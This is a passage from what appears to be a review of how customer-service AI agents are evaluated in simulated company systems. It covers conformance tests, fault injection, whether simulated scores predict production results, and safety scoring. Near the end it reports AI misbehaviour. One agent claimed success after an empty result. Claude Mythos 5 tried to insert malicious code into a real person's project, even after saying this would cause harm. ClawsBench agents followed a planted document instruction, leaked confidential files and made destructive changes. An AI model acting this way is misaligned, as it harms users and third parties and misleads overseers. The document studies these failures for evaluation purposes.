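| Number of tasks and runs, the margin of error and the formula for pass^k | GPT-5.4's pass^20 on Thinkingbox is 25.3% or 30.6%, depending on the formula |
| Treatment of crashed runs | If crashes count as failures and 1% of runs crash at random, pass^20 can't exceed about 82% |
| Cost and time | On the airline tasks, o4-mini scored 56% for $11 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% for $180 |

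Researchers should report the cost of the whole evaluation, including the customer model and any judge, and state whether it includes discounts for repeated input. Princeton's figures exclude those discounts, so they may overstate what a company would pay. Time matters too, because a customer is waiting. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on the banking tasks when searching with command-line tools, but GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long.

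Evaluators should also publish the number of successes for each task. Readers could then calculate pass^k for any *k* up to the number of runs, and see whether an agent fails a few kinds of request every time or many kinds occasionally.

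## Checking a simulated system against the real one

A precise score can still mislead a company if the simulated software behaves differently from the real software. A tester can find such differences by loading the same records into both systems, sending both the same request, and comparing the replies and the changes to the records.

### Requests nobody planned for

Pysklo and colleagues count an Agent-Diff replica as successful if it matches the original on *R\**, the requests that the tasks use. The benchmark covers 108 operations across four services, and a task takes an average of 5.3 calls if the agent makes no unnecessary ones. An agent that gets lost makes requests outside *R\**, which this criterion does not cover.

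In the run where Claude Haiku 4.5 reported success after an empty result, the task was to gather files into a Box hub, which takes as few as three calls. Without documentation, the agent tried Box's collections feature instead, and the replica returned an empty value when the agent asked it to update a file. The agent was wrong to claim success, but an error message might have prompted it to look for the right feature. How much of the failure was the agent's own therefore depends on what the real Box would have returned.

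Weak agents probably make unexpected requests more often, so a replica may be accurate for a strong agent but inaccurate for a weak one. A replica can make an agent's score too low by rejecting a valid but unusual request. It can also make the score too high by rejecting a harmful request that the real service would have accepted, because the agent's mistake then has no effect.

Pysklo and colleagues also set a stricter standard in their definition than in their tests. The definition requires identical outputs, but the tests send the same requests to the real service and the replica and compare field names, data types, error codes and the way long results are split into pages. The researchers also use a language model to probe the real services with invalid parameters, missing fields and boundary values, and they reproduce any undocumented errors it finds in the replicas. This covers some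 unplanned requests, but it is better suited to malformed calls than to sensible calls to the wrong feature.

### A conformance test, step by step

A conformance test checks that the simulated service answers a request as the real one does. For ClawsBench, Li and colleagues followed the same four steps for each of their five services:

1. Capture: a script sends requests to a real account and saves each request with its response.
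2. Compare: the copy receives the same requests, and the researchers compare its responses with the saved ones at every level of nesting. They look at field names, data types, the form of empty lists and the side effects of writes.
3. Test: automated tests repeat these comparisons, so a programmer can run them again after changing the copy.
4. Track: a file lists which operations the copy supports, which have recordings and which have tests.

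For example, if a script adds a label to an email in the real system, the tester saves the system's response and fetches the email again to see what changed. The simulated system must return a response with the same fields, and its version of the email must show the same change when fetched.

| Service | Operations in the copy | Recordings | Tests | Documented quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
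| Google Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Google Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Google Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

A quirk is a surprising behaviour of the real service. Docs has the most quirks despite having only three operations, so the number of operations is a poor guide to how much work it takes to copy a service.

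The totals don't show the gaps in individual services. Gmail has 33 recordings for 62 operations, so at least 29 operations have none. Slack has more recordings than operations, but the copy of Slack lacks 38 operations that the real service offers. An agent that tries one of these will fail on the copy, though it might have succeeded on the real service.

Li and colleagues made or refreshed the recordings in March 2026, within two weeks of their experiments. Anyone who uses the copies later should record the responses again, because a copy can keep passing its old tests after the real service has changed.

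### The bugs these tests found

The table shows six of the 11 classes of bug that Li and colleagues fixed before testing agents, with the two about empty values combined. The last column describes how these bugs would likely have affected an agent.

| In the copy | In the real service | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A write returns the whole record | The reply contains only a few fields | It can confirm its change without a second call |
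| A list gives full details of every item | The list gives a summary | It doesn't have to open each item |
| An empty field or list appears in the reply | The reply omits it or presents it differently | Code that works on the copy may crash on the real service |
| A write triggers the wrong change of status | The status follows the service's own rules | It takes the wrong next step |
| A calculated value never changes | The service recalculates it | It relies on an outdated figure |

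The first class was the most common. The other five were fields that should depend on the requested format, fields that should depend on the type of item, default fields that the real service leaves out, missing default items, and wrong nesting. Several of the 11 give the agent more information than the real service would, so an untested copy may well make agents look better than they are.

Li and colleagues left two known differences between their copies and Google's services. The calendar copy always includes two fields that Google sometimes omits. They point out that no grader uses these fields, although an agent could read them. The Docs copy handles comments and permissions itself, whereas Google handles them through Drive. This makes tasks simpler, but an agent that follows Google's real interface could wrongly look for them in Drive.

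### The right shape and the right values

A simulated system's reply can have all the right fields and still contain false information. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) measured the accuracy of the fields and the content separately. It simulated parts of three web applications, including two online shops, and compared the simulated replies with those of working services in 110 short scenarios.

One shop's payment service declines charges above $100. Two simulators built from recorded traffic approved a test charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined payments. A third simulator, which adapts the most similar recorded response, produced responses with the right structure in all eight payment scenarios but the right values in only three.

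Zhang's own method is an emulated backend, in which a language model writes each reply. The table gives averages over 14 pairs of services:

| Simulator | Right shape | Right shape and values |
|---|---|---|
| Replays recorded traffic | 11% | 0% |
| Applies patterns found in the traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Adapts the most similar recorded response | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
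| Language model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

The first two methods were at a disadvantage because the recordings for two of the three applications left out the content of replies. Zhang also chose many scenarios that don't occur in ordinary traffic. The low scores therefore don't measure how well recordings reproduce everyday requests, but they do show that recordings are a weak basis for testing limits and exceptions, which customer-service policies are often about.

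Someone copying another company's product usually has no access to its source code, and a stronger model helps little without it. Two stronger models together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that the original model failed without the code. Giving the original model one example response for each operation helped much more. It raised the share with the right shape to 77% and the share that also had the right values to 40%, which is still far too low for records that decide whether an agent passes.

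Checking values is harder than checking shapes because IDs and timestamps legitimately differ between runs. Zhang used code to compare the fields that should match and sent uncertain cases to two judge models. A person decided the cases on which the judges disagreed. Of 330 runs with the source code, 324 had the right shape, and 304 of those also had the right values. Checking only shapes would have missed the errors in the remaining 20, which included wrong currency conversions. A builder can look for such errors by testing values just below, at and just above every limit in the policy.

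### Replaying real interactions

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built copies of workplace and social apps. They sent the real apps' servers both valid calls and deliberately invalid ones, with wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory settings. A language model then wrote code to reproduce the servers' responses.

Researchers tested the copy of Lark, a workplace suite, by replaying 50 recorded interactions, half of which had succeeded and half failed. Before each replay, they reconstructed the records the real service had held at the time. Otherwise, the copy might have rejected a call just because a calendar was missing.

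The copy agreed with Lark on whether a call should succeed for 47 of 50 calls (94%). A copy based only on the documentation agreed on 29 (58%), rejecting 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepting 8 of the 25 invalid ones. Pysklo and colleagues argue that all the information needed to build a replica is public, except for some edge cases that probing can reveal. The Lark result suggests that this probing is essential.

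With 50 interactions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%. The figure also covers only one app, and agreement on success doesn't mean the replies were identical. Anyone repeating this test should choose interactions that weren't used to build the copy.

Liu and colleagues tested AgentOrch's simulated services by replaying each call from reference workflows recorded on the real ones. The results matched 98.54% of the time by the benchmark's main measure. The final effects matched in 99.32% of runs, and the sequence of calls differed in 2.8%, or about 90 of 3,220.

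This is strong evidence that the simulator handles correct workflows accurately. But agents often depart from those workflows. Even Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, choosing its calls one at a time, produced the right effects and output in only 55.3% of runs. A company with both backends could also check the simulator on the kinds of mistakes agents make by replaying a sample of failed agent runs on test accounts of the real services.

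### When the simulation fails silently

An invented company has no original to compare with, so its builder has to find errors in other ways. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contact records. The agent had to email quarterly updates only to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In pilot runs, the environment gave wrong results in four ways without reporting an error:

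- A query in a format the software didn't recognise returned an empty list, so the agent learned that nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled a field name, the software ignored the filter and returned the whole database.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't notice that it had looked up the wrong client.
- A broad search returned the 50 contacts who best met the rules, because the records were stored in the order the generator had created them. The agent couldn't reach ineligible people however widely it searched.

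All four faults looked like the agent's own behaviour. An agent that emailed everyone after a misspelled filter would seem to have ignored the consent rule, while the 50-contact limit made the agent look safer than it was. No test had exposed the limit. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent.

The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. He then made the software report these errors and wrote a script of 15 checks to run before each experiment. The analysis also had silent errors. A summary table left out one of the rules, so it showed zeros for a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs.

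A builder can test for some of these faults without knowing the correct answer to any query. Adding a filter should never increase the number of results. The counts of clients who have and haven't consented should add up to the total, and shuffling the stored records shouldn't change which clients match. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses a similar check on counts and acknowledges that the check misses some faults. For example, if the software omits the same client from every list, the totals still add up.

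Real services can also fail silently, and the same paper measured one such fault in real APIs. If the real product ignores misspelled filters, the simulated copy should too, but the evaluator's log should record it so that readers of the results can tell a backend fault from a bad decision by the agent.

### Conditions that simulations leave out

A simulation can answer every request correctly and still be easier to work with than a live system. Liu and colleagues chose simulation partly to avoid rate limits, delays and changing records, all of which an agent may face in deployment. In Agent-Diff, software between the agent and the services supplies the login details, so the agent never has to renew an expired login.

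Each omission in the table tends to make scores too high, but some agents benefit more than others:

| Missing condition | What the agent doesn't have to do | Agents that benefit most |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Find out whether a slow request went through | Those that repeat a request at once |
| Rate limits | Wait, or choose its calls carefully | Those that search exhaustively |
| Expired logins | Log in again and resume the task | Those that give up after an error |
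| Simultaneous edits by others | Read a record again before changing it | Those that read early and write late |
| Partial failures | Work out which changes took effect | Those that trust a general success message |
| Inconsistent old records | Resolve a conflict or ask someone | Those that use the first match |

Missing features have the opposite effect, because the agent can't use a method that would succeed on the real system. The two kinds of omission may partly cancel out, but a builder has no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

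The database in Voroshilov's study included 15 duplicates that conflicted with other records for the same email address. In ten runs without pressure from a manager, the agent searched with the correct criteria but still contacted one to five people per run whose records didn't clearly show that they were eligible. A clean database would have prevented all of these mistakes.

Delays are most dangerous when the agent is making a change. Suppose an agent requests a refund and the service issues it, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent retries, the customer may get two refunds. But retrying is correct if the service never received the request. A builder should simulate both cases, so that an agent can't pass by always retrying or never retrying.

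To test how an agent handles simultaneous edits, the environment can change a record between the agent's read and its write. Many systems, including one of the services in Zhang's study, give each record a version number and reject updates based on an old version. The test is whether, after a rejection, the agent reads the new record and reconsiders its change or forces the original change through.

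### Adding faults to an evaluation

A builder can add many faults without changing the backend. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds them between the agent and the tool server by delaying or altering the results. Some faults are permanent, some clear up on their own, and others come and go in bursts.

The right response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), retrying after a timeout succeeds half the time, while retrying after a refused permission always fails. An agent that retries everything will therefore do well on timeouts and waste calls on refused permissions.

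*ReliabilityBench* (2026) also includes rate limits, lost connections, incomplete replies and outdated data, but not expired logins or simultaneous edits. The outdated data comes from caches, which store copies of records to speed up replies. An agent can act on an outdated record, although Pysklo and colleagues treat caching as irrelevant because the agent can't see it.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with real tools, then repeats the run with a fault in one of the tool responses. It replays the saved responses for as long as the agent makes the same calls, then switches to the live tools. A developer can then add a safeguard and test it against the same fault. Across 12 types of fault, the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong result, not by crashing. This fits the finding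 of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, that incomplete or outdated results lowered success more than visible errors did.

The number of faults per episode also needs attention. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the probability of a fault for each step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. With a 10% chance per call, about 65% of ten-call episodes would contain at least one fault. The study uses the same random seeds for every system it compares, so that no system gets easier faults by chance.

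Company logs can show how often each fault occurs in practice. An evaluator should then run the same tasks with and without faults and report both scores. In AgentOrch, agents scored higher on runs with added faults than on runs without them, but the two groups contain different workflows, so Liu and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the faults.

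## Whether results in simulation predict results in production

A company tests an agent in simulation to learn how it will do with real customers. It may want to predict any of three things:

- A level: the agent will resolve 80% of requests.
- An order: version B will do better than version A.
- A failure: the agent will sometimes issue the same refund twice.

Evidence that a simulation predicts an agent's average score in production isn't evidence that it predicts how versions of the agent will rank or what mistakes they will make, and the same is true in reverse. If the simulated customers are too patient, every version may score ten points too high while the best version still comes first. A simulation can also get the average score right and the ranking wrong, by overrating some versions and underrating others. A double refund in simulation shows that the agent can make this mistake,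 but not how often it will happen with real customers. If the simulated payment service never loses a confirmation, the double refund may not appear in simulation.

A direct check requires testing the same agent in simulation and in production, and published checks seem to be rare. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing agents in software, simulated and physical settings, but leaves open whether results from one setting hold in another.

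### Four versions of a card-support agent

*Screen Before You Serve* compares real and simulated conversations with four deployed versions of Nubank's Card Delivery agent, which helps customers in Brazil who are waiting for a bank card. The simulated conversations come from Snowglobe, a simulator whose language models play the customer and write the replies to the agent's tool calls. The researchers used half of a set of 8,000 real conversations to configure Snowglobe and kept the other half, 1,000 per version, for comparison. They then generated 250 simulated conversations with each version.

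For comparison, the researchers built a simpler simulator from two prompts, one for the customer and one for the tool replies. Unlike Snowglobe, it did not plan scenarios in advance or have rules for keeping tool replies consistent.

The simulated customers wrote far more than real customers, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19, and took six turns instead of three. Only 22.4% of simulated customers wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 89.0% of real ones.

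The researchers next compared the conversations' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On average, Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real ones than to off-topic conversations. The simpler simulator's conversations were too, and they were closer to the real ones than Snowglobe's for one version and tied for another. The test mainly shows that both simulators produced conversations about bank cards.

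Seven experts then read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the newest version, without the tool calls, and tried to tell them apart. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall. Labelling a conversation as real if the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, and as simulated otherwise, would be right about 83% of the time across all four versions.

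The most relevant comparison used a judge model that checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as not looking up the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate:

| Conversations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

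Both simulators predicted levels with an average error of 5.7 percentage points, but Snowglobe was much better at predicting the order of the versions. It correctly put version 4 first and version 2 last, and ranked five of the six pairs of versions correctly. The simpler simulator put version 4 last and ranked only two pairs correctly.

Snowglobe predicted the size of a change much less reliably. Version 2 was 2.9 points worse than version 1 with real customers but 22.5 points worse in simulation. Version 3 was 4.5 points better than version 1 with real customers but showed no improvement in simulation, so a team that relied on the simulation might have discarded it.

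### How much four versions can show

*Screen Before You Serve* describes the correlation of 0.74 between Snowglobe's failure rates and the real ones as high, but with only four versions, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A random ranking of the versions would put at least five of the six pairs in the right order one time in six. More conversations per version would make each failure rate more precise, but there would still be only four versions to compare.

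The same judge model graded the real and the simulated conversations. If it misses something that annoys customers, it will miss it in both, so the two sets of scores can agree without predicting customer satisfaction.

Gupta compared evaluation scores with satisfaction for about ten variants of the card-delivery agent. The two variants whose failure rates fell most, by about 20 to 25 points, also gained the most in satisfaction, while one that improved little in testing gained almost nothing. This is better evidence on whether testing ranks versions correctly. But the starting version could only search help articles or transfer the customer, and later ones gained tools for tracking and replacing cards. Even a fairly crude test might have detected such large improvements.

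The size of an agent's improvement in testing didn't predict the size of its improvement in production. The failure rate of Nubank's debt-management agent fell by only 3.5 points in testing, yet satisfaction rose by 40 points, slightly more than for the card-delivery agent.

### Two live tests at Nubank

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop Card Management, a successor that handles a wider range of requests. The researchers tested five versions in simulation and measured how often each one transferred a conversation to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of conversations and the fifth in 16.0%. The second, third and fourth versions all had higher rates than the first.

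Nubank then ran an A/B test, giving some customers one agent and some another. Compared with Card Delivery, Card Management raised the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human, by 4.90 percentage points. Nubank measures satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. This score rose by 36.69 points, with a margin of error of about four points.

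This is a large gain for customers, but it doesn't directly test the simulation's prediction. The simulation compared the first and fifth versions of Card Management, while the live test compared Card Management with an older agent that could do less. Card Management's extra abilities may therefore account for much of the gain. A live test of the fifth version against the first would have shown whether the improvement found in simulation also occurred in production.

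The second test came closer because it changed the model within one agent. The researchers tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to replace GPT-5.2. In the live test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points, satisfaction didn't change measurably, and the slowest replies became about 25% faster.

The simulated results for these two models didn't clearly favour the new one:

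| Failure in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not gathering the right information from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card wrongly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Not retrieving the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Leaving the conversation incomplete | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Qwen3.5 was worse on a simple average, at 20.9% against 17.2%. The researchers still chose it for its strengths, then revised the prompt so that it would fail less often to retrieve the card's status. The simulation was useful because it exposed a specific fault that they could fix before customers encountered it. But the live result depended on the researchers' judgment and the revised prompt as well as the scores.

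Only versions that passed the screening went live, so the study can't show how many good ones the simulation rejected. The three weaker versions of Card Management might have pleased real customers. Nubank could find out by checking a few rejected versions for safety and then giving them to a small share of customers. According to Gupta, Nubank already launches new versions to 1% of traffic.

Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. They have a commercial interest in a favourable result, though the paper also reports unflattering figures, including the length of the simulated conversations. A replication by a company with no stake in the simulator would be more convincing.

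The paper also states that "backend behavior, latency, persistent state, and side effects" remained untested. Snowglobe emulates the backend without a database, so these properties need separate tests.

### Six versions of a food-delivery agent

A second company has published results from a simulation that does keep records. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The team trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 and deployed six successive versions.

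Each version attempted the same 559 simulated cases. To pass a case, the agent had to take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and leave the right final records. A separate review checked the same conversations for other faults, such as poor service or a wrong statement about policy. The last column compares the new model with GPT-5.4, which served other customers during the same period. Satisfaction is the share of ratings that were four or five stars.

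| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed fault | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.02 points |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.87 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.13 points |
| 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.34 points |
| 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.73 points |

The pass rate alone was a poor predictor of how the versions ranked in live satisfaction. It ordered only 9 of the 15 pairs of versions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. Version 3 had the highest pass rate but did worse than GPT-5.4 with real customers. Version 5 passed fewer cases than version 3 but did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with real customers.

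Jiang and colleagues compared versions by a combined score that gives equal weight to the pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed fault. They deployed a new version only if its score was at least as high as its predecessor's, so the score was almost bound to rise over time. The score ranked 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, but any other measure that improved over the same months would have agreed with it.

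The live figures are also imprecise, because few customers leave ratings. The reported significance tests imply a margin of error of roughly four points for most of the comparisons with GPT-5.4. The apparent drop from version 0 to version 1 and version 5's small lead could therefore both be due to chance. The overall improvement from the early versions to the last two is more convincing.

Using two scores also protected against a misleading result. One experimental version handed customers to a human in the first turn, so it had faults in only 1.88% of conversations, fewer than any deployed version. But it passed 15.1% of cases. Jiang and colleagues don't treat even the combined score as a forecast of satisfaction, and they require a live comparison before a new version replaces the current one.

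### Forecasting failures from real conversations

OpenAI uses another method to predict how often a new model will misbehave. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the new model write its own. Researchers then count the failures. The customers' messages and the mix of requests are real, so the researchers don't have to simulate either.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested its prediction method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at data from the released model, so they could not adjust the method to fit that data.

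*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of failure whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance, although such prompts may still be good at revealing that a failure is possible.

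Predicting how often each failure would actually occur was harder. The paper on the same work compares the forecasts with the assumption that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For failures whose frequency changed a lot, the forecast was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons, which is encouraging but a small sample.

Testing an agent on recorded conversations works best for failures that appear in a single reply. If the agent cancels the wrong order halfway through a conversation, the rest of the recording no longer matches what has happened, and the evaluator needs a simulated customer and backend to continue the conversation.

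Companies that have run many A/B tests could check a simulation against all of them. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) does this for recommendation systems, using 55 past tests. It creates a simulated user for each person in a test, based only on information from before the test began, and compares the predicted number of page visits with the real one. Recommending products is very different from changing a customer's records, but the same design would suit a company that has run many versions of an agent.

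### A simulated vending business and a real shop

Researchers have also compared simulation with reality by having models run small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine over a long period, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for a human doing the same job.

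Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how the simulated results carried over. In the first phase of this experiment, *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, a small fridge with a self-checkout, for about a month and lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked.

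The simulated results might have led a reader to expect a profit, so they failed to predict how well the agent would do in production. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the model, the tools and the products all differed. The customers also differed: in the simulation they were software, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the agent did worse in production mainly because human customers could talk to it.

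The simulation did reveal that the model could act on false beliefs about its own business, as it later did in the real shop. In a simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to restock the machine and eventually tried to close the business. In the real shop, Claude told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. But nobody in the simulation pressed the agent for discounts, so a good simulated result was no evidence that it would refuse them.

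Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times. Weekly losses became rare, but the agent still nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions and offered to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. These failures came from requests that a benchmark author probably wouldn't think of.

Andon Labs used its real-world experience to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. If a real trial's results can't be compared statistically with a simulation's, the trial's most practical use is probably to reveal failures that can be tested in every later model.

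Simulation results also depend heavily on how the builder designs the business, so results from one simulated vending business may not predict results even in another. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines and pay for every visit to restock one. Four of the five models did worse than a simple rule for ordering stock.

Andon Labs later had agents run a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about this work, Petersson (2026) warned that such trials are hard to compare. Nobody can rerun the same months at the café with a different model. The café lost money under Gemini and seemed to do better after GPT took over, but Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand.

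His team's solution is to copy a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and continue in simulation. After Gemini, on a real station, played a song closely associated with Nazi marches, the team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. A model that refused all 25 times could still play the song in up to about 11% of such trials, but the replays give far more information than the single broadcast.

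### Reweighting a score to match real traffic

Even if every simulated case were realistic, a benchmark's overall score could mispredict how an agent would perform at a particular company, because the company's mix of cases differs from the benchmark's. Benchmark designers choose tasks that cover many situations, challenge good agents and can be graded automatically. Jiang and colleagues, for example, generate a simulated case for each point in a company's procedures where a different fact would require a different action. A situation that arises a thousand times a day may therefore count no more towards the score than one that arises once a month.

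A company can correct for this if it has the agent's score for each type of case. The reweighted score is

*S* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate on case type *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that type's share of the requests the agent will receive. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a bank compares two agents on a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| Type of case | Share of benchmark | Share of bank's requests | Agent A | Agent B |
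|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my card? | 20% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Replace my card | 40% | 25% | 80% | 76% |
| I don't recognise this charge | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50% |
| Score with the benchmark's mix | | | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Score with the bank's mix | | | 86.5% | 90.1% |

Agent A's reweighted score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 86.5. Both scores are higher and Agent B is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

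These figures may be too imprecise to justify choosing Agent B. Questions about a card's location now determine 70% of the score, but the benchmark has only 20 of them. This raises the margin of error for Agent A from about 8 points to about 10, so the 3.6-point difference between the agents could easily be chance. Adding more card-location questions would improve precision most.

The bank should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake could do. Agent B fails half of the cases about unrecognised charges. These failures affect only 2.5% of all customers, but a wrong answer about possible fraud may do much more harm than a wrong delivery date. The bank could use Agent B for cards and send unrecognised charges to staff. If it does, it should leave those charges out of the agent's expected workload and recalculate the shares. Gupta notes that transferring difficult cases to humans can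 raise satisfaction while lowering the self-service rate, so the bank should report both.

Results in production can also vary by type of case. In the last period that Jiang and colleagues studied, satisfaction with their model was 5.87 points higher than with GPT-5.4 for complaints about food quality but 3.29 points lower for refunds and compensation. Each type had few ratings, so these differences are uncertain. If they are real, a company with mostly refund requests would do better with GPT-5.4.

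Reweighting corrects the mix of request types but assumes that an agent succeeds equally often on simulated and real cases of the same type. That may be false if the benchmark's refund requests are harder than ordinary ones or its customers are more patient. Reweighting also can't account for a type of request that the benchmark leaves out, and companies rarely share the private conversations that would show outsiders the real mix. A company can check its own forecast by recording the success rate it expects for each type before launch, then comparing it with the rate in a random sample of real cases of that type. The simulated cases need correcting if these rates differ. If they match but the overall score doesn't, the company has misjudged its mix of requests.

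## Measuring safety in a simulated company

A success rate counts a forgotten refund and a customer list emailed to a stranger as one failure each, even if it accurately predicts performance in production. A safety score has to distinguish between them, because the company can still issue the refund but can't take back the email.

### Why a chat test isn't enough

A typical chat test checks whether a model refuses a harmful request. This is a poor measure of an agent's safety at work, where an ordinary request can lead to harm if the agent handles it badly. Asking the agent what it would do is also an unreliable way to predict its behavior.

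In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared what models said with what they did. During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise. The researchers later replayed the episode with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that this person was real. With enough of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. When it resumed the task instead of being asked, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

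In a simulated company, the evaluator can look at what the agent did. The table shows four kinds of violation that Li and colleagues found in ClawsBench, their simulated office:

| Violation | What an agent did | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden write | Changed contracts although a legal review said to wait until clients knew | Altered contracts |
| Data sent to the wrong person | Shared confidential contracts without checking what it was sharing | New permissions on confidential files |
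| Obeying a planted instruction | Followed a comment in a document that contradicted the user's request | The change the comment asked for |
| Destructive overreach | Created at least 23 permanent email filters when the user wanted a single clean-up | Filters nobody requested |

The evidence is the same whether the agent admits, denies or never mentions the change. Having a model judge the transcript is a weaker safeguard, because the judges described earlier often approved forbidden writes.

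The records include emails an agent sends, but they don't capture every leak. A bank's agent, for example, can tell a caller another customer's address without changing the database. To detect this, a builder can give every invented account distinctive details and search the agent's messages for any that belong to someone else. The builder should also count forbidden calls that a tool rejected, as CRM-Agent-Bench does.

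### Safety and success in ClawsBench

ClawsBench uses 24 of its 44 tasks to measure safety. Each gives the agent an opportunity to do harm, and code scores the final records. An agent can score up to 1 for finishing the task without a violation and as low as −1 for doing something harmful and irreversible.

An agent that does nothing scores 0. Inaction is less harmful than a leak because the user can still do the job later, but it earns no credit, since otherwise an agent that never acted would appear careful.

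An average of these scores would be misleading, because an agent that scored 1 on half its runs and −1 on the other half would average 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of safety runs with a negative score, called the unsafe action rate, and the share with a score of at least 0.8, which they count as safe completion. They measure ordinary success on the other 20 tasks.

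The table shows results for six models from early 2026, all run in the same agent software, OpenClaw, with full instructions. The last column is the remainder, which includes inaction and incomplete work.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 42% |
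| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 51% |

Models with higher success rates weren't consistently safer or less safe. Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite tied for the highest unsafe action rate, though Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate and Flash-Lite succeeded much less often. But six models are too few to rule out a link between success and safety, and none of the differences between individual models was statistically reliable. Opus 4.6's unsafe action rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%.

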